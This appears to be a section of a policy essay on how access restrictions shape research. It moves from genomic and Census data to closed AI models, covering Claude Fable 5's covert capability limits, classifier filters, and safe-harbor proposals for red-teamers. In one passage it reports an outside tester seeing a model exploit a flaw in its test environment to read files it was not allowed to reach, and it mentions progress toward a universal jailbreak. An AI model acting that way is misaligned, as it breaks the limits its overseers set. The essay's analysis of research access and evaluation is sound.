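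The Census centers' effect on the variety of research is also less clear. Economists near a new center moved toward topics and methods common in research with confidential data. Some of those topics were new to them, but economics as a whole could become narrower if many researchers moved toward questions the same records can answer. Nagaraj and colleagues raise this possibility and call for more research on it.

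### Why open and controlled datasets are hard to compare

A more direct approach is to compare how often scientists use open and controlled genetic datasets. Dov Greenbaum and colleagues tried this with the International Cancer Genome Consortium, which controls access to some of its data, and the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers make their data public. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* (2012), which describes the consortium's access office, objects that Greenbaum's group compared the number of visitors to the open project's website with the number of research projects approved to use the controlled data. Viewing a website takes much less effort than starting a research project.

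Even comparing the number of papers that use data from each could be misleading, because scientists might prefer one collection for reasons other than its access rules. The consortium collects data on cancer patients from research teams, while the open project relies on volunteers who submit their own data.

Suppose a controlled dataset leads to 50 papers and an open one leads to 40. If the controlled dataset would have led to 70 papers with open access, the restriction prevented 20 papers, even though the controlled dataset led to more papers than the open one.

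This selection problem can make restrictions look more or less harmful than they are. Celera's genes were less promising than the others, so a simple comparison exaggerated the harm from its terms. Census records are restricted partly because they describe individual people and companies in detail, and that detail also makes them valuable. Economists' papers using these records were 50% more likely to appear in a top-five journal than the same economists' other papers. The records are unusually good, and economists may save their best ideas for a project that takes so much effort, so this difference doesn't show that restricting data improves research.

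Some volunteers would not have shared their genomes if anyone could download them, so without access controls a genomic dataset may be smaller or may not exist at all.

### How far the findings apply to AI

The effect sizes from studies of genes, mice and Census records can't simply be applied to AI models, but small obstacles probably matter there too. Unclear terms, an annual report or an hour's drive can put off researchers who would qualify for access. Newcomers and speculative projects are also likely to lose the most, and surveys of current users would miss many of these losses.

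The mouse and Census studies also give some support to structured access. NIH's agreement with DuPont made Cre-lox mice free for noncommercial research, but DuPont could still charge companies. The new Census centers kept the security rules. Research increased in both cases without full openness, so AI developers could probably enable more research by making limited access cheaper and simpler, even if they never published their weights.

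An approved dbGaP user, however, gets the underlying records, whereas someone with an ordinary AI API gets only the model's answers. A genetic repository that worked like an API would answer questions about its volunteers without letting scientists see any genomes. Evidence from repositories therefore probably understates how much closed models hinder research into how models work.

Scientists who use a model only as a tool, by contrast, can get access more easily than dbGaP applicants. A student can open an API account in minutes without a professor's status, a university's signature or a committee's approval. The delays at dbGaP are therefore weak evidence of how API access affects that student's research. They are more relevant to programs that offer specialist models or free credits to approved researchers.

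The people who control access also have different interests. NIH's committees apply published rules meant to protect research participants, and they don't sell the data. AI developers sell the models that researchers want to study, and they may lose customers if a study finds serious faults or helps a competitor. Celera and DuPont are closer comparisons in this respect, and their terms appear to have reduced research even though academics could get access. But Celera let academics see the gene sequences themselves, which resembles Google DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 3's weights to approved academics more than it resembles an ordinary API.

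Researchers can often replace a closed model more easily than a gene sequence or a set of Census records. They can study how language models do arithmetic using an open-weight model, but to study a particular gene they need its sequence. Closed models should therefore hold back research less than restricted data does, except in studies of a particular closed model or of abilities that open models lack. Models also go out of date much faster than gene sequences, so a year's delay in studying one model may matter less in the long run if the findings would not have applied to its successors.

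None of the four studies can show how publishing weights would affect developers' willingness to build new models. Aghion and colleagues found that scientists did not create fewer new mice after the agreements, but a new mouse costs far less than a leading AI model, and academic scientists don't usually make mice to sell them.

The record at dbGaP suggests that developers could give approved institutions a copy of a model's weights under contract, an option between an API and public release. NIH has shared sensitive genetic data this way tens of thousands of times and found few violations. The risk would be greater with a leading AI model, because many more people would want a stolen copy and a single leak could make the weights available to everyone.

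## Developers' control over what can be studied

Like Celera and DuPont, the developer of a closed AI model sets the terms for research that could affect its own business. Critics worry that it can tilt research in its own favor without ever banning a study. Their case, the entrenchment argument, goes like this:

1. The developer decides who may use the model and for what.
2. Some research threatens the developer's interests by exposing faults or helping a competitor.
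3. Researchers choose questions that they expect to have enough access to answer.
4. Published research therefore makes the developer look better than it would if outsiders had full access, which in turn weakens the case for giving them more.

### How well the evidence supports the argument

Developers control access to closed models. They write the terms of use, choose who gets credits or specialist models, and can withdraw API features that researchers rely on. But governments can overrule them. On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic suspended all access to it because of a US export-control directive, according to an update to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Access later resumed, but any study using the model that week would have stopped.

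Developers' interests also conflict with some research. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones, and research on how to train better models can come close to doing that. But many studies benefit the developer. A paper that uses Claude to find a drug target is good publicity for Anthropic, and a researcher who reports a security flaw may save the company a lot of trouble.

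The evidence that researchers adapt their questions is weaker. Nearly all the academics Bucknall and Trager interviewed said that access had shaped their choice of projects, but they complained mainly about missing features and information, not about companies trying to block unwelcome studies.

The conclusion about published research is the weakest part of the argument. Access rules can prevent many studies without skewing the published findings overall. Suppose 100 studies of a model are worth doing and half would make it look bad. If the rules prevent 10 studies of each kind, 40 of the remaining 80 are unfavorable, which is still half. If they prevent 20 unfavorable studies and only 5 favorable ones, the unfavorable share falls to 30 out of 75, or 40%. The conclusion depends on something like the second case, and there is little direct evidence of it for language models.

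Medicine offers some indirect evidence. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favorable results. But a drug company often designs the trial it pays for, whereas an AI developer usually has no part in studies run through its API.

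A closer comparison is Meta's work with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and to give them access to it, so they could not easily ask about data they had never heard of.

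Spiesberger and colleagues were able to find reworded test questions throughout Olmo 3's training data because its developer had published the data. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can search the training data of GPT or Claude the same way. The literature will therefore contain more reports of such faults in open models, even if closed models have just as many.

However, researchers have published many unflattering results about closed models using only an API. They showed that GPT-4's answers changed between versions and that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of examples could remove its refusals. If developers are suppressing criticism of how their models behave, they have had limited success. The argument that developers control what can be studied is more convincing for training data and model internals, because outsiders can't start those studies.

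### Terms, suspensions and filters

Developers' terms that forbid building competing models can affect academic work. In 2023 Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples they generated with an OpenAI model. They forbade commercial use of Alpaca and gave OpenAI's terms as one reason. The research went ahead, but the terms limited what others could do with the result.

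A developer can also close a researcher's account. Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of film frames. Midjourney banned Southen while he was collecting examples, then banned two more accounts he opened to continue. He published anyway, but a student whose thesis depended on one account might have given up. A few known cases can't show how often researchers are banned, or how many people avoid a topic because they fear a ban.

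Automatic filters probably affect more researchers than bans do. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted users can reach, but separate programs called classifiers check requests to Fable and stop it from answering some of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a filter interrupted 20.9% of Fable's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable's score of 84.3% therefore partly reflects Opus's work. Mythos, without those interruptions, scored 88%.

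Another test, ProgramBench, requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Anthropic reported scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos but none for Fable, because Fable's cybersecurity filter blocks the task. Outsiders with access only to Fable could not check the Mythos scores.

Another filter affects the study of how models reason. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several recent Claude models may refuse a prompt that asks them to fill in a scratchpad before answering, because the scratchpad could reveal their hidden reasoning. Researchers have often used scratchpads to follow a model's steps. They can still ask for a short explanation or read Anthropic's summary of the reasoning, but neither is the same as the steps themselves.

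Biologists faced the broadest restriction. At launch, Fable's filter redirected most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic loosened the filter in August 2026 and cut blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wrote that Fable still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Funded projects also carry conditions. Anthropic's science grants, for example, exclude fine-tuning. Researchers who use Fable must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, a rule it introduced for all its Mythos-class models. Anthropic promises to use this data only for safety and to log every time an employee looks at it. A team testing Anthropic's safeguards may still dislike giving the company a record of its methods before the work is published.

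### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In all these cases the researcher can at least tell that something has gone wrong. But when Anthropic launched Fable on June 9, 2026, it also limited the model in a way that users could not see.

The launch announcement said Fable would hand requests in three areas to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to inform users whenever this happened. The 319-page system card described a fourth restriction on requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and AI chip design.

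Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a blog about language models, preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable would not switch to another model or tell the user anything. Anthropic would instead make its answers less effective, using one of three methods:

- changing the user's prompt
- adding a steering vector, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction
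- applying a small set of extra trained weights, much like a LoRA adapter

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The affected share of those organizations' own traffic could be much higher. Assuming all the affected requests came from them, Anthropic would have weakened about 3% of their requests if they sent 1% of all traffic, or about 30% if they sent 0.1%.

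The hidden limits could have misled research as well as slowed it. Suppose a university team had measured how well Fable could help build a training system, to judge whether AI might soon speed up its own development. The team would have tested a deliberately weakened model and understated the risk. Anthropic itself assessed this risk using Mythos. The team would also have had trouble noticing the problem without token probabilities, which can reveal undisclosed changes to a model.

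Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, so a careful reader could have known that such limits existed. But nobody could tell whether a particular answer had been affected.

AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai made the entrenchment argument, pointing out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others who tried to do the same. According to the system card, Anthropic's staff used Mythos extensively before its release.

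Fortune (2026) reported that Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the top model would not use it to develop frontier AI and everyone else could. This would remove the leader's advantage, but it would also help every other developer, including any with poor safeguards, and outsiders would have to trust the leader to restrain itself.

### Anthropic's reasons and the reversal

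Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also argued that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that if those terms were not enforced, Fable would mostly help the companies most willing to break them.

These reasons may be sincere, but a rule that slows down rivals for the sake of safety also protects Anthropic's sales, so outsiders can't tell from the rule which motive mattered more.

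Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the limits. Users can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. In a statement that Willison quoted, the company said that it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false alarms. On June 10, the day after the launch, it called this choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and promised to make the limits visible.

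Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. Under the new version, the web and mobile apps pass a flagged request to an Opus model and tell the user. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the customer has set up a substitute model. Anthropic also disclosed in the revised card that early prototypes of the hidden limits, which it did not launch, had made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning.

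Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In September, its documentation still listed frontier model development as a category of refusal and warned that harmless machine-learning work could trigger it. Customers pay for these refusals even if they receive no output. Anthropic says that charging for them discourages large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it charges only in categories where it measures few false alarms, but it does not give the false-alarm rate.

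Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives a fairly short list of blocked work, which includes training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips. The list does not include interpretability, bias or most safety testing. However, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a researcher who uploads a technical paper on training could trigger one without asking a forbidden question. Users can report mistakes, but Anthropic decides what to do about them.

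The episode is good evidence that a developer can secretly restrict research, partly because of its competitors' progress. It is also evidence that public criticism can work, since Anthropic changed course in a day. Critics could object only because Anthropic had published the policy, which a less forthcoming company could have kept secret.

### Safe harbors and rights of access

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue them if they follow rules on matters such as privacy and disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, the developer promises not to suspend their accounts for the research. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

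A developer that decides for itself which researchers are acting in good faith could still favor friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that developers let a trusted third party, such as a university, vet researchers, and that they give suspended researchers a proper way to appeal. Bucknall and Trager's independent board would serve the same purpose for deeper access. Either body could approve a researcher but would still need the developer to provide the model.

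Europe has gone furthest in turning these ideas into rules. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains a version of both safe harbors. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree that if evaluators meet certain conditions, they will not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for running tests or publishing the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the code among the rules the company's compliance policy covers.

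The code is voluntary and concerns only severe, large-scale risks, so it would not help a linguist who wanted token probabilities. Developers also choose the evaluators, although they have to publish their criteria.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets regulators, rather than companies, decide which researchers get data. The access rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants to study the risks these services pose to society applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence and the project's security. If the regulator approves the application, the company must provide the data or ask the regulator to change the request. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for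 obstructing researchers' access to public data.

| Approach | Who selects the researchers | What they get | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | The developer or a third party | Protection from lawsuits and suspension | Depends on the developer's promise |
| EU code of practice | The developer, using published criteria | Access for testing severe risks, and protection from retaliation | Voluntary |
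| Digital Services Act | A national regulator | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Binding |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Access to a model for an official evaluation | Binding |

The Digital Services Act was designed for services such as Facebook and Google Search, and it does not clearly apply to a language model sold through an API. The AI Act does cover such models. It lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But those experts answer the Commission's questions about compliance and risk, so this power gives other researchers no right to investigate questions of their own.

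None of these measures would have dealt fully with the hidden limits in Fable. A safe harbor protects researchers from punishment, but they also need to know whether they are testing the model they asked for. Requiring Anthropic to mark every altered answer would have helped more, and would have demanded little of the company beyond the extra time to build sturdier safeguards.

### What developers say in reply

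Developers have published some unfavorable outside findings themselves. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that an outside tester saw the unrestricted version of the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as minor and gave transparency as its reason for reporting it. Its Fable 5 announcement also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a jailbreak that would work on any request.

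Companies also pay for research that may embarrass them. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists created a fund of more than $10 million for independent work on AI safety. OpenAI also invites studies of its models' weaknesses through its credits program.

These examples count against the idea that developers want only praise. They are weaker evidence about the literature as a whole, because the company chose the testers and decided which findings to put in its report. A company can also publish a minor incident more easily than one that would delay a launch.

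Some restrictions seem to prevent harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease with help from Mythos. Two of the three teams of generalists did better than all three teams that included specialists in plant disease. The test had only six teams, so the result is far from conclusive. But a model that can substitute for rare expertise could also help someone who wanted to create a disease. The case for limiting work on training infrastructure is weaker, since Anthropic itself is unsure how much harm that work would do.

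### Depending on open releases

The most practical option for researchers who dislike a developer's terms is to use an open-weight model. This works well for many questions, because no filter stops them from studying how a model reasons, no one can suspend their account, and a government directive can't switch off a copy already on their own machine. But it doesn't help with questions about a particular closed model, such as how often Fable's filters block harmless work.

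But developers also set the licenses for open-weight models. Meta's license for the Llama 4 models, which can process images, grants no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there. A researcher in Berlin can find the weights online but has no permission to study them.

Developers can also stop publishing weights. After releasing GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released no open-weight language model until GPT-OSS in August 2025. Meta promoted Llama as an open alternative for years, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but kept its strongest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, closed.

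Research now relies heavily on Alibaba continuing to publish the weights of its Qwen models. By Dunivin's count, about 22% of the early-2026 papers that used a single family of language models used Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, researchers could switch to DeepSeek or Kimi, but their developers could stop too, for the same commercial reasons.

If developers stopped releasing open models, researchers would still have the existing ones. They could use these to study the basic workings of language models for years, much as they still learn from GPT-2. Work on new abilities would suffer first, because the best open model would fall further behind with every closed release. The current lag is a few months because of what developers have chosen to publish so far, and none of them has promised to continue.

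Publicly funded models such as Apertus give researchers some protection, since a university sells no competing product and so has less reason to withdraw its model. But to guarantee independent research on advanced AI, a government would have to pay for a far larger model or give researchers a legal right to study companies' models.
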